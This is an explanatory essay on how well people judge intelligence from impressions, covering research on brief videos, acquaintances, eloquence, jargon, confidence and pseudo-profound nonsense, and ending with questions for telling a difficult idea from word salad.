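Judgments of extraversion, roughly how outgoing and energetic someone is, became much more accurate with more viewing time, but judgments of intelligence did not improve. Only 24 people watched the whole conversation, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Still, the difference makes sense because a chatty person keeps chatting throughout a conversation, while two students getting acquainted have little reason to work through anything difficult.

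Which minute the judges watched made more difference. Ratings of intelligence from the first minute had an accuracy of only .11, compared with .30 for the third minute and .26 for the fifth. Carney and colleagues suggest that people are nervous at first and then begin to act more like themselves. Judges who saw just five seconds from the third minute reached .34, while those who saw the entire first minute reached .12. Each of these groups had only about 25 judges, so the figures are uncertain, but a judge should probably give little weight to how someone handles the introductions.

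In the online discussion *Is IQ what we actually need to know?*, one participant calls guessing someone's IQ after five minutes of conversation "a standard parlor trick". Another replies that they often overestimate people. The second participant's view fits the measurements better. Someone who ignored the conversation and guessed 100 for everybody would have a typical error of 15 points, the standard deviation of IQ. A judge with an accuracy of .21 who used their impressions as well as possible would reduce it to about 14.7 points.

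Those judges only watched. People taking part in a conversation can also ask questions, but this didn't appear to help in the second study by Driebe and colleagues, where even the pooled ratings had an accuracy of only .12 after three-minute speed dates.

That figure probably understates how well the daters could judge intelligence. The only measure of intelligence was a 20-question vocabulary test, which is less precise than the eight tests that the 88 filmed men took. The daters were also all first-year psychology students, who probably differ less in intelligence than the general population does, and smaller differences are harder to see. For example, judges with an accuracy of .30 among people whose IQs have the usual standard deviation of 15 would have an accuracy of only about .21 among students with a standard deviation of 10, if their errors stayed the same size.

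### People who know the target

Friends and family judge a person's intelligence little better than strangers do, despite years of contact. Bratko and colleagues cite a correlation of .29 between measured intelligence and acquaintances' ratings. Kleisner and colleagues give .31 for close acquaintances, compared with the .38 for strangers who watched a film with sound. The comparison may overstate how well individual strangers judge, since researchers often pool several strangers' ratings but ask only one acquaintance. Even so, these figures don't support the idea that knowing someone for years makes a person an accurate judge of their intelligence.

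People are not much better at judging themselves. Their estimates of their own intelligence usually correlate about .3 with their test scores.

People's ratings of their own intelligence agree more closely with their acquaintances' ratings than either agrees with test scores. Bratko and colleagues cite a correlation of .52 between self-ratings and ratings by close acquaintances. In their own study of Croatian twins, the two twins' estimates of a parent's intelligence correlated .60. This agreement could come from real knowledge, or from drawing the same doubtful conclusions from the same facts. Earlier research had found that parents' education and job status predicted their children's ratings of their intelligence. The twins also rated fathers as more intelligent than mothers, though research has found no consistent difference in overall intelligence between men and women.

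People may misjudge intelligence partly because the word covers so many abilities, and acquaintances might judge a single ability more accurately. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested six abilities in 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds, who also rated themselves and their peers. The students had some insight into both their own and their peers' numerical ability. The fourteen-year-olds had some insight into their peers' verbal ability but none into their own.

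*Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews this study and later ones, reports that verbal ability is often a blind spot, meaning other people judge it better than the person does. This could be because friends hear the person explain things every day and can compare them with other people they hear. So if someone says they are bad with words and their friends disagree, the friends are more likely to be right.

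### Better and worse judges

Even if friends do little better than strangers, some kinds of judge might do better than others. Christoph Heine and colleagues investigated this in the German experiment Hedrih describes, which used 198 judges and 50 one-minute videos. The people in the videos read a weather report aloud, described something they had recently enjoyed, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short role play. After each video, the judges rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale.

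The judges took the same three tests of cognitive ability that the targets had already taken. They also completed measures of empathy, personality, well-being and the ability to recognize emotions. Heine and colleagues could then compare good judges with poor ones.

Accuracy differed between judges by more than chance would explain. Judges tended to be more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at recognizing emotions or more satisfied with their lives. The good judges relied on articulation, content and vocabulary, which were all valid cues. Gender, empathy, openness and curiosity about others made no difference, although Heine and colleagues had expected women and people high in these traits to judge better. In the earlier study by Carney and colleagues, women were more accurate than men at judging intelligence (.25 versus .18), but the difference fell just short of statistical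 significance.

The links that Heine and colleagues found were all modest. According to RiotIQ's forum post *The good judge of intelligence*, none was stronger than .23, and the correlation between a judge's own intelligence and their accuracy was about .21. At that size, the brighter of two randomly chosen judges would be more accurate about 57% of the time. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because ratings of 50 videos measure a judge's skill imprecisely. Even so, RiotIQ overstates it when concluding that "it takes one to know one". Many less intelligent judges must have been more accurate than brighter ones, and recognizing emotions mattered about as much as intelligence did.

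In the second experiment on faces, Olderbak and colleagues found that students who scored higher on a reasoning test were no better at judging intelligence. People who were better at recognizing emotions judged more accurately in the first experiment, but not in the second. Photographs may contain too little information for a bright judge to use. The valid cues that Heine's good judges used were all in the targets' speech.

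About 72% of Heine's judges were university students, and many studied psychology, so they may have known which cues to look for. The general public might do worse. The judges also saw the targets only on video, so they couldn't ask them to explain a vague answer. RiotIQ expects longer meetings in person to produce better estimates. That is plausible if the judge uses the time to ask hard questions, but the five-minute films, the speed dates and the ratings by acquaintances all suggest that ordinary contact adds little.

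### Targets far above the judge

None of these studies was designed to test how well people judge someone much smarter than themselves. Most didn't measure the judges' intelligence, so we can't tell which targets were smarter than their judges. Very intelligent targets are also rare. Even a sample of 600 people from the general population will include only about 14 with IQs above 130, and probably no more than one or two above 145.

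The rating scales also have a ceiling. Carney and colleagues asked judges to place each student in one of five IQ bands, the highest being "127 and above". A judge who thought one student had an IQ of 128 and another 160 had to give both the same rating.

The Prague photographs provide the closest thing to direct evidence. A curve fit the relation between IQ and apparent intelligence slightly better than a straight line did, and men with IQs above 140 looked less intelligent than the trend would predict. Kleisner and colleagues speculate about evolutionary reasons, but the curve's advantage was barely significant, and few people have IQs that high, even among university students. Dunning's explanation of the perfect scorer who looked average can't apply here, because the judges saw only photographs and had no answers to mark wrong.

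Researchers could test this better with Heine's data, because the judges and targets took the same tests. They could check whether each judge ranked the targets who scored higher than the judge as accurately as those who scored lower. If judges have a ceiling, those with average scores should rank the weaker targets reasonably well and the strongest ones almost at random, while the brightest judges should rank both about equally well. The overall link between intelligence and accuracy can't show whether there is a ceiling, because bright judges might just be better at noticing vocabulary in everyone.

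### What one impression is worth

Consider again a stranger who impresses a judge more than 98% of people do, which is two standard deviations above average. If the judge's accuracy is .3, which is generous for a single judge, the stranger's expected IQ is only

100 + 15 × .3 × 2 = 109.

The rest of the impression comes from other things, such as the stranger's looks, confidence or use of jargon, or the judge's mood.

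People who make this impression will not all have an IQ of 109. Squaring the accuracy gives .09, so impressions account for 9% of the variation in IQ and leave 91% unexplained. The standard deviation is the square root of the variation, so the IQs of people who make the same impression have a standard deviation of

15 × √(1 − .09) ≈ 14.3.

An IQ of 130 is 21 points above 109, or 21 / 14.3 ≈ 1.47 standard deviations. On a normal curve, this gives the stranger about a 7% chance of having an IQ above 130. That is about three times the 2.3% chance for a person chosen at random, but the odds are still about 13 to 1 against.

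Now suppose the judge's accuracy is .7, about the best that Gifford and Reynolds' five cues would allow. The expected IQ rises to 100 + 15 × .7 × 2 = 121, and the remaining standard deviation falls to about 10.7. An IQ of 130 is then .84 standard deviations above the expected value, so the stranger has about a 20% chance of exceeding it. Even an exceptionally good judge who is this impressed should expect to be wrong about four times out of five when judging someone's IQ to be above 130.

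| Accuracy | Example | Expected IQ | Chance of being below 100 | Chance of being above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .06 | One judge, photographs of men in Prague | 102 | 45% | 3% |
| .22 | One judge, short videos | 107 | 33% | 5% |
| .30 | An acquaintance | 109 | 26% | 7% |
| .70 | Ideal use of five good cues | 121 | 2.5% | 20% |

At an accuracy of .3, the stranger is more likely to be below average than to be above 130.

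Meeting the stranger again helps only somewhat, because a second impression partly repeats the first. Borkenau and colleagues found that impressions of the same person from different episodes correlated .43 on average. If impressions of intelligence correlate that strongly and each has an accuracy of .3, the average of two has an accuracy of about .35, the average of six about .41 and the average of fifteen about .44. Someone who still seems two standard deviations above average after six different occasions has about a 10% chance of having an IQ above 130. Borkenau and colleagues likewise found that judgements of personality improved little after six episodes.

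These calculations assume that impressions and IQs both follow normal curves, and that the relationship between them is a straight line at every level. The second assumption is the weaker one when the person being judged is very able. If the judge can't distinguish levels of ability above some point, the line flattens near the top, and people with IQs of 130 and 160 make much the same impression. The calculations may then still work for estimating the chance that someone's IQ is above 130, but they would be little help in estimating how far above.

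The calculations also assume that the stranger comes from the general population. In a group with a higher average, the estimate should start from that average instead of 100. If a university physics department has an average IQ of 125 and a standard deviation of 10, a member who makes no special impression on the judge has an expected IQ of 125 and about a 30% chance of being above 130. That is about four times the chance for the stranger who greatly impressed everyone at dinner.

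## Eloquence, jargon and confidence

A stranger who impresses nearly everyone at a dinner usually does so by talking well. They speak with energy, sound sure of themselves and use words that the other guests only half know. Intelligence can produce all of this, but people can also learn it without being unusually intelligent.

### An actor lectures on game theory

In 1973, the researchers Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether a speaker's delivery could make up for a lack of content. *The Dr. Fox Effect*, by Knight, describes their hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave even experienced students satisfied that they have learned something when the content was irrelevant, contradictory or meaningless.

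Researchers hired a professional actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and introduced him as Dr. Fox, with an impressive invented biography. He lectured for an hour on mathematical game theory in the education of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about, with another half-hour for discussion. The lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions, pointless jokes and references to unrelated topics. The 55 people who heard it, in three audiences, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated it as clear and stimulating, and none of them realized it was nonsense.

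More than 90% of listeners said the lecture had stimulated their thinking. But nobody asked them whether they had understood it, as David Walker points out in a comment on the experiment, and a baffling lecture can be stimulating. In the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, one participant describes a similar problem with university course evaluations. Students are asked whether the professor was available and the workload reasonable, so they end up giving high marks to awful classes.

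The experiment also had no comparison group. Every audience got the same actor, false biography and nonsensical talk, so we can't tell how much of their good opinion came from his delivery and how much from his supposed credentials. None of the listeners were game theorists, who would probably have noticed within minutes that the talk was nonsense.

In a follow-up experiment, 207 students watched lectures that varied in content and delivery, then rated them and took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content, but when it was expressive, the amount of content made no difference to the ratings. However, students who saw expressive lectures also did better on the test. Coats and Smidchens had earlier found that listeners learned more from the same script when lecturers delivered it with more gestures and vocal variety.

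Lively delivery is a merit in a teacher, perhaps because people pay more attention. But it also makes the lecturer's intelligence harder to judge, because it hides how much the lecture contains.

Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the original experiment in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), and students in every sample again rated the empty lecture highly. This time the researchers also asked the students whether they had learned anything, and the students did not think they had. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, presents this as contradicting the 1973 study. The new result contradicts the claim that a good performance fools people about their own learning, but confirms that students will praise a lecture that taught them nothing.

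After a twenty-minute talk on consciousness, a listener can ask whether it was impressive and, separately, what they learned from it. The answers may be very different. A listener who learned nothing has no reason to treat their enjoyment of the talk as evidence that the theory is good. Learning nothing doesn't prove that the theory is empty, though, since the talk may have been far too advanced for them.

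### Whoever speaks first

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people come to seem competent in a group. TIME's *Competence* (2009) describes how they put 68 students into teams of four and asked each team to organize an imaginary environmental charity, with a $400 prize for the best team. Afterwards the team members rated one another, and independent observers rated them from videos of the sessions.

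Both groups gave the people who had spoken most the highest ratings for qualities such as general intelligence, and were more likely to see the quiet members as conventional and uncreative. These ratings could have been fair, because people with more to contribute may talk more, and nobody could say objectively who had the best ideas about an imaginary charity.

Anderson and Kilduff therefore ran a second study with mathematics problems from the GMAT, a business-school admission test. It had 100 students, again in teams of four, who each privately told the researchers their score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. Once more, teammates thought the people who spoke up most were the best at mathematics. Being second or third to give an answer also improved a person's standing, even if they only agreed with someone else.

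Paton (2009) quotes Anderson's figures in *Survival of the loudest*. The most dominant quarter of the students offered answers 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the least dominant quarter, although the two groups were equally good at mathematics.

Suppose dominant and quiet students are both right 70% of the time when they answer. Over 100 problems, a dominant student will give about 44 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and a quiet student about 25 right and 11 wrong. Teammates who remember how often each person helped will think the dominant student is much better. They should instead compare the share of answers that were right, which is the same for both.

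According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, the talkative students gave more wrong answers than the others. That would happen even if they were just as able, because they answered more often. Answering more often doesn't explain another finding, reported by TIME, that the students whom teammates rated as most competent had given the most answers but not the most correct ones. Some quieter teammates must have got a larger share of their answers right.

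About 94% of the time, teams adopted the first answer anyone called out. That may have done little harm if the first answer was usually right, but the press reports don't include how often it was. These students were in a better position than most judges because they had the problems in front of them and could have checked the answers, yet they still seem to have judged their teammates largely by how much they talked.

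In more recent experiments, described in the University of Kent's *Socially dominant individuals are more confident but not necessarily more competent*, people who strive for dominance were more confident in their decisions than others but no more accurate.

Confidence still has some value as a cue. Anderson told an interviewer that confidence and ability often go together, but that the link is often weak or absent. Confidence is more useful when it varies than when someone sounds equally sure of everything. If someone is certain about one question and doubtful about another, a listener can at least guess which answer is more likely to be right.

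### Needlessly long words

Many people try to sound intelligent by using difficult words. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language in an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said they had. Nearly two-thirds said they used a thesaurus to do this.

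Oppenheimer then tested whether using long words makes a writer seem more intelligent. In the first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application to study English literature at graduate school. Some read the original, some read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and the rest read a version with a third as many replacements. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain acceptance). The average score was 0.67 for the original, −0.17 for the partly altered version and −2.1 for the fully altered version.

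Using a thesaurus this mechanically could simply have made the writing worse, so Oppenheimer compared two published translations of the same paragraph by the philosopher René Descartes, one more complicated than the other. In another experiment, he replaced the many long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. He also made text harder to read without changing the words, by using an ugly typeface or a printer low on toner. In all these experiments, students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

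| What students read | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes, with his name on it | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, presented as anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Application essay, plain or ugly typeface | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Application essay, normal or faint printing | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer argues that people treat ease of reading as a sign of an intelligent author. When a text is hard to read, they judge the writer to be less intelligent, even if the typeface is the reason. The faint printing had the opposite effect because readers could tell that the printer was the cause and overcorrected for it.

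Oppenheimer's statistics are weaker than his phrase "extremely robust" suggests. By the usual two-sided tests, differences as large as the main ones in the first four experiments would each turn up by luck about 5% to 10% of the time if the changes had no effect. The four results are more convincing together because they all point the same way. In the Descartes experiment, plain wording also mattered less than a famous name. It raised the author's rating by less than a point, while Descartes's name raised it by more than a point and a half.

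A reader who marks writers down for every long word will underrate some able writers. Oppenheimer cites research by Pennebaker and King, who found that students who used more long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Those students presumably knew the words they used, whereas a computer chose the words in Oppenheimer's altered essays for their length.

The experiments also used readers who could work out what the text meant. Oppenheimer warns that people who can't follow the vocabulary might react differently, and that the results may not apply to conversation. He suggests the effect could even reverse if readers believed that difficult writing tends to come from intelligent people. At the dinner, a listener who thinks "consciousness is a hard subject" has an explanation for being confused, like the readers with the faint printing, and may give the stranger too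 much credit.

### An equation that means nothing

Readers seem to give extra credit for mathematics they can't assess. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to read two abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Both abstracts came from good journals, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

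On average, the equation raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points. The 69 readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The 84 readers from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 readers from other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Only 16 readers had medical degrees, too few to say much about.

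General experience of research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that knowing mathematics does reduce it, but he didn't test this, and science graduates may differ from the others in other ways. He also cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant brain science to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the padded explanations more satisfying, but neuroscientists did not.

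Eriksson's readers rated the research, not the researcher's intelligence, so his results don't directly contradict Oppenheimer's. Still, it is odd that long words put readers off while an equation impressed them. One possible reason is that Oppenheimer's readers had to get through the long words to understand the text, while Eriksson's could skip the equation and still follow the rest of the abstract. Another is that an equation looks like proof of a skill the reader lacks, while most people know that anyone can find long words in a thesaurus.

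If that is right, jargon will impress people most when a clear explanation contains only a little of it and it comes from a field they respect but don't know. A stranger who explains consciousness in plain English and mentions quantum field theory twice may seem smarter than one who talks about quantum field theory for twenty minutes.

### Inventing a good explanation

Researchers define bullshit as talk meant to impress without concern for whether it is true. In two studies with 1,017 participants, Turpin and colleagues found that people who were better at producing it also tended to be more intelligent.

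Dolan (2021) describes the method in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*. Participants said how well they knew each of ten concepts. Six were real, such as general relativity, and the researchers had made up the other four: "subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction", "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance". Some participants then wrote the most convincing explanation they could of every concept, with instructions to be creative if they didn't know one and not to worry about the truth. The others rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations of the fake concepts were and, in the second study, how intelligent each writer seemed.

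The participants also took a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. The writers whose made-up explanations were more convincing scored higher on both, and raters judged them more intelligent. Readers who took a good explanation of "neural acceptance" as a sign of intelligence were therefore right on average, even though the explanation was worthless.

The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Bullshit and Intelligence* (2021), calls the link between bullshitting and intelligence modest. Turpin and colleagues suggest that bullshitting may have evolved as a low-effort way to gain status, but Novella sees no need for this theory. Intelligent people are better at putting ideas together and expressing them, which also helps them explain something false. This simpler account fits the results well, because a good explanation of a fake concept needs vocabulary, a sense of what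 the words might mean and some consistency between sentences, much like a good explanation of a real one.

Turpin and colleagues measured people's willingness to bullshit by how much they claimed to know about the four fake concepts. According to The Oikofuge's *More About Bullshit*, willingness was unrelated to skill at bullshitting, and people who claimed more knowledge tended to score lower on both ability tests. Some of them may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, since "genetic autonomy" sounds like a term from a biology lesson.

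The participants who wrote explanations did so because a researcher had told them to, whether or not they would normally make things up. Nobody at a dinner has asked the stranger to invent anything, so a stranger who bluffs has chosen to. If the listener could tell that the stranger was bluffing, a polished bluff would be evidence of intelligence, but the choice to bluff would be slight evidence against it. The bluffing would also be a good reason not to believe the theory.

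### When a speaker has practised the cue

Speaking well can be a sign of ability on average and still mislead you about a particular person. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are exceptionally able, and that 12 of these 20 speak well, compared with 16 of the other 80. Then 12 of the 28 good speakers (43%) are exceptionally able, compared with 8 of the 72 poor speakers (11%). Speaking well is quite a strong cue in this example, yet most of the good speakers are not exceptionally able.

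Now suppose that 20 of the less able researchers who speak badly take a course in public speaking and become good speakers. There are now 48 good speakers, and the 12 exceptionally able ones make up only 25% of them, barely above the 20% for researchers in general. Nobody's ability has changed, but speaking well is now much weaker evidence of exceptional ability. A judge who still relies on the old figure of 43% will be much too impressed by good speakers, especially those who took the course.

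Dr. Fox is an extreme case because his fluency came from his training as an actor, so it was not the sign of understanding that fluency usually is. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of anyone whose living depends on sounding good, such as a salesperson or a television pundit. They may also be very intelligent, but their delivery is poor evidence of it because they would have worked on it whether or not they were intelligent.

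The way speakers are selected can even reverse the cue, making the poor speakers in front of an audience more likely to be exceptionally able than the good ones. Suppose a conference invites every researcher in the example who is either exceptionally able or a good speaker. It will invite the 48 good speakers, of whom 12 are exceptionally able, and 8 poor speakers, all of whom are exceptionally able because they could not have been invited otherwise. Real organizers can't identify ability so reliably, and they invite some poor speakers for bad reasons, so the reversal will usually be weaker or absent. Still, someone who speaks badly but has done well in a field that rewards good speakers probably has some other strength.

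### Polished writing after AI

Until recently, anyone who wanted a well-written page had to write it or find someone who could. With AI systems such as ChatGPT, people with no training in writing can now produce text with good grammar, a wide vocabulary and a clear structure in seconds.

Many people use language models for professional writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated from these words that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

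In the lens model, AI can make a judge less accurate by weakening the link between people's writing and their intelligence. Suppose the quality of people's writing correlates .4 with their intelligence, and a judge's ratings correlate .6 with the quality of the writing. If the judge has no other information, their accuracy is .4 × .6 = .24. If AI reduces the first correlation to .1, the judge's accuracy falls to .06, about as low as that of a single judge looking at photographs of men's faces in a Prague study. The judge reads as carefully as before and can't tell from the writing itself that anything has changed.

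Employers seem to have noticed that AI writing tools made tailored job applications easier to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work, were tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before the tools arrived, but not afterwards.

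Galdin and Silbert then used a model of this market to estimate what would happen if employers could no longer learn anything about ability from written applications. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This assumes that employers find no other way to tell applicants apart, so an employer who sets a short paid trial would be less affected.

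In science, complex writing may even have become a bad sign. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, analysed about two million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published later in a journal if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if AI had probably helped to write them. Some authors may be using AI to make weak results look stronger, although the study can't show why any particular paper wasn't published, and software that detects AI writing makes mistakes.

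The change also has a good side. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted AI then posted more papers, with the largest increase among those who were probably not native English speakers. Some of them must have been very able people whom readers had underrated because of their clumsy English. Reviewers who used to take awkward sentences as a sign of a weak mind will now make that mistake less often.

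## Telling difficult ideas from word salad

To tell whether a speaker's words express an idea, a judge has to examine what the speaker is claiming, because the quality of the prose doesn't settle the question. This is hardest when the claim is too difficult for the judge to understand.

Suppose two guests at the dinner each say something the listener can't follow. The stranger says that awareness is the recursive horizon through which information becomes present to itself. A mathematician says that for every positive number ε, only finitely many triples of coprime positive integers with *a* + *b* = *c* satisfy *c* > *d*^(1+ε), where *d* is the product of the distinct primes that divide *abc*.

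The mathematician has stated the abc conjecture, one of the most famous problems in number theory. The stranger's sentence is word salad, a string of impressive words with no recoverable meaning. The two may feel alike to the listener, because most of the words are familiar and the subject seems important, but the listener couldn't explain either sentence to anyone else.

### Indifferent to truth, or impossible to make clear

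Psychologists use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which depends on the speaker's attitude to the truth. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) explains that a liar has to think they know the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true.

G. A. Cohen, another philosopher, looked at the text instead of the speaker. He considered a text bullshit if it is "unclarifiable", which *The Dunning–Kruger Effect of Bullshit* (2025) explains as sounding profound but losing its apparent meaning when someone tries to pin it down. An unclear text can be respectable if somebody can make it clear, but it is bullshit in Cohen's sense if every attempt either leaves it as obscure as before or turns it into a different claim.

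Cohen's account is more useful to the listener, who can't see the stranger's motives but can ask what the sentence means. The motives may also be irrelevant. Someone who has worked on a theory of consciousness for ten years may care deeply about the truth and still be talking nonsense. A car dealer who says a car does 50 miles to the gallon, without knowing or caring whether it does, has still made a clear claim that the buyer can check.

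One good explanation is enough to show that a text has a meaning, but a text that ten people have failed to explain may still have one. A verdict of word salad is therefore always provisional, and a judge who knows little about the subject should be less confident in it than one who knows a lot.

### Rating random sentences

Pennycook and colleagues wanted sentences that nobody had meant anything by, so they took ten from two websites that randomly arrange impressive words into grammatical sentences. One was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The first website used words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the author of *Quantum Healing*, and the second used a list of profound-sounding words that its creator had compiled.

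They asked 280 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to think about what each sentence might mean and rate how profound it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More than a quarter of the students averaged above 3, and fewer than a fifth averaged below 2.

In a second study, American adults rated random sentences and real tweets by Chopra that the researchers had picked for their vagueness. The tweets averaged slightly higher, at 2.77 against 2.46. Ratings of the two sets correlated at .88, so people who rated the random sentences highly tended to rate the tweets highly too. This suggests that a random generator can supply most of what readers liked about the tweets, though it doesn't prove that the tweets mean nothing.

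In the student study, those who scored higher on a vocabulary test tended to give the random sentences lower ratings (r = −.37), as did those who scored higher on word problems that have a tempting wrong answer (r = −.33). Religious students gave somewhat higher ratings, as did believers in the paranormal in the second study. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people who think analytically are more likely to blame the sentence when they can't find a meaning, while others blame themselves or don't notice the problem.

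To check whether the analytical readers were just harder to please, the researchers added well-known motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and dull statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The quotations averaged 3.05, the nonsense 2.72 and the dull statements 1.44. Readers who did better on a set of reasoning problems tended to rate the quotations further above the nonsense, with a correlation of .23.

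A fourth study, with 232 people, gave weaker support. The correlation was only .10, small enough to be chance, though it was .19 among people who did not report knowing who Chopra was. The better reasoners also rated the real quotations slightly lower, so part of their advantage is probably a general reluctance to call anything profound.

The results are a little hard to interpret because the rating scale had no option for "meaningless". Readers who thought a sentence was gibberish had to give it a 1, the same rating as readers who thought it was obvious. The meaningful statements were also all easy to understand, which is a bigger limitation for anyone judging a possible genius. Someone who gave a 1 to everything they couldn't follow would have scored very well in these experiments, but would also have dismissed the abc conjecture. The studies show that many people accept nonsense, but they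 don't measure how well anyone can tell it from a difficult truth.

### Feeling sure

People are also poor judges of how well they spot nonsense. *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by the Slovak psychologists Čavojová, Šrol and Brezina. The people who were worst at detecting pseudo-profound sentences tended to overestimate their skill and to think they were better than their peers.

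The University of Waterloo's *Illuminating human bias and our ability to be misled* describes earlier research in which Shane Littrell and Jonathan Fugelsang found the same thing among Canadians and Americans. They called it a blind spot. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the bullshit blind spot* reports that it appeared whether people judged the statements quickly or after reflection, and that the people best at detecting bullshit underestimated their ability.

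This pattern is open to the same statistical objection as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but the practical lesson is the same whichever explanation is right. If people who are good at spotting nonsense and people who are bad at it feel about equally sure, then a listener's feeling of having seen through someone, or of having met a deep thinker, is almost no evidence that the listener is right. The listener also needs a reason they could explain to someone else.

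### Crediting a guru with depth

In Oppenheimer's experiments, needlessly long words made an unknown applicant seem less intelligent. But Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that when readers admire an intellectual, they too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In his view, readers who trust an author assume that the author has something worthwhile to say, so when they can't find it, they conclude that it must be too deep for them to understand.

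This is partly reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a famous philosopher's book contains a deep idea. If it does, the reader has an 80% chance of failing to understand it. If it contains nothing, the reader is certain to fail, because there is nothing to understand. After failing, the reader should put the chance of a deep idea at

(.9 × .8) / (.9 × .8 + .1 × 1) ≈ 88%.

For an unknown author who started at 20%, the same calculation gives about 17%. The reader is therefore right to keep trusting the philosopher far more than the unknown author. But failing to understand has lowered both figures, so a reader who thinks more highly of the philosopher after a baffling chapter has made a mistake, unless something else in the chapter was impressive.

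Sperber adds that the mistake can grow as it spreads. Readers who have decided that a text is deep tell others, who then start with more trust and work harder to find depth in it. The author's reputation can become much greater than anyone's understanding of the text justifies.

Jim Davies, writing in the newsletter eSkeptic, argues that people who struggle to find meaning in a text value that meaning more because of the struggle. He calls this "idea effort justification." Cohen blamed something similar for his youthful enthusiasm for the French Marxist Louis Althusser. He had struggled through the work of Althusser's school in French, and when he managed to find a reasonable idea in it, he thought the idea more interesting than it was. Davies adds that obscure writing isn't necessarily bad. A reader can correct for the effect of effort by asking whether the idea would seem remarkable if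 a friend had mentioned it over lunch.

### Five tests

The listener at dinner can also question the speaker. Five tests are worth trying, roughly in this order, although each can give the wrong answer.

A listener can begin by asking the speaker to restate the claim in plain words. The mathematician could explain that "coprime" numbers share no common factor, and that *d* is small when the three numbers are made by multiplying a few small primes repeatedly. The conjecture is that three numbers like that rarely satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The stranger might say "awareness is how information notices itself". When the listener asks how information can notice anything, the stranger may fall back on "being aware involves information". That is clear, but hardly anyone would deny it, and it isn't the original claim.

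But restating an idea in plain words can lose something essential. The mathematician's restatement leaves out ε, and the claim is false without it. A generous listener can also spoil the test by supplying a sensible meaning and giving the speaker credit for it, so the speaker should do the restating. Even then, a good bullshitter, who is likely to be bright, may produce something that sounds fine.

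The next step is to ask for an example. The mathematician can give 3 + 125 = 128. Since 125 is 5 × 5 × 5 and 128 is seven 2s multiplied together, *d* is only 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, much less than 128. A more typical sum is 4 + 11 = 15, where *d* is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330. The stranger might describe noticing that you have been daydreaming. That is an example of awareness, but it isn't clear what makes it an example of a recursive horizon. It also helps to ask for something that would not be an example, because a speaker with a definite idea can usually say where it stops applying.

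Some real ideas come without examples. For instance, mathematicians can prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power is sometimes rational. Let *r* be √2 raised to the power √2. If *r* is rational, it is an example. If *r* is irrational, then *r* raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals 2. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show which of the two candidates is an example.

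The listener can then ask what would make the claim false. The abc conjecture would be false if, for some ε, there were infinitely many exceptions. When ε is 0.1, the equation 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception, because 128 is greater than 30 to the power 1.1, which is about 42. Even a million exceptions wouldn't refute the conjecture, but it is clear what would. If the stranger replies that the theory would be false "if awareness weren't recursive", the listener still doesn't know what would make it false.

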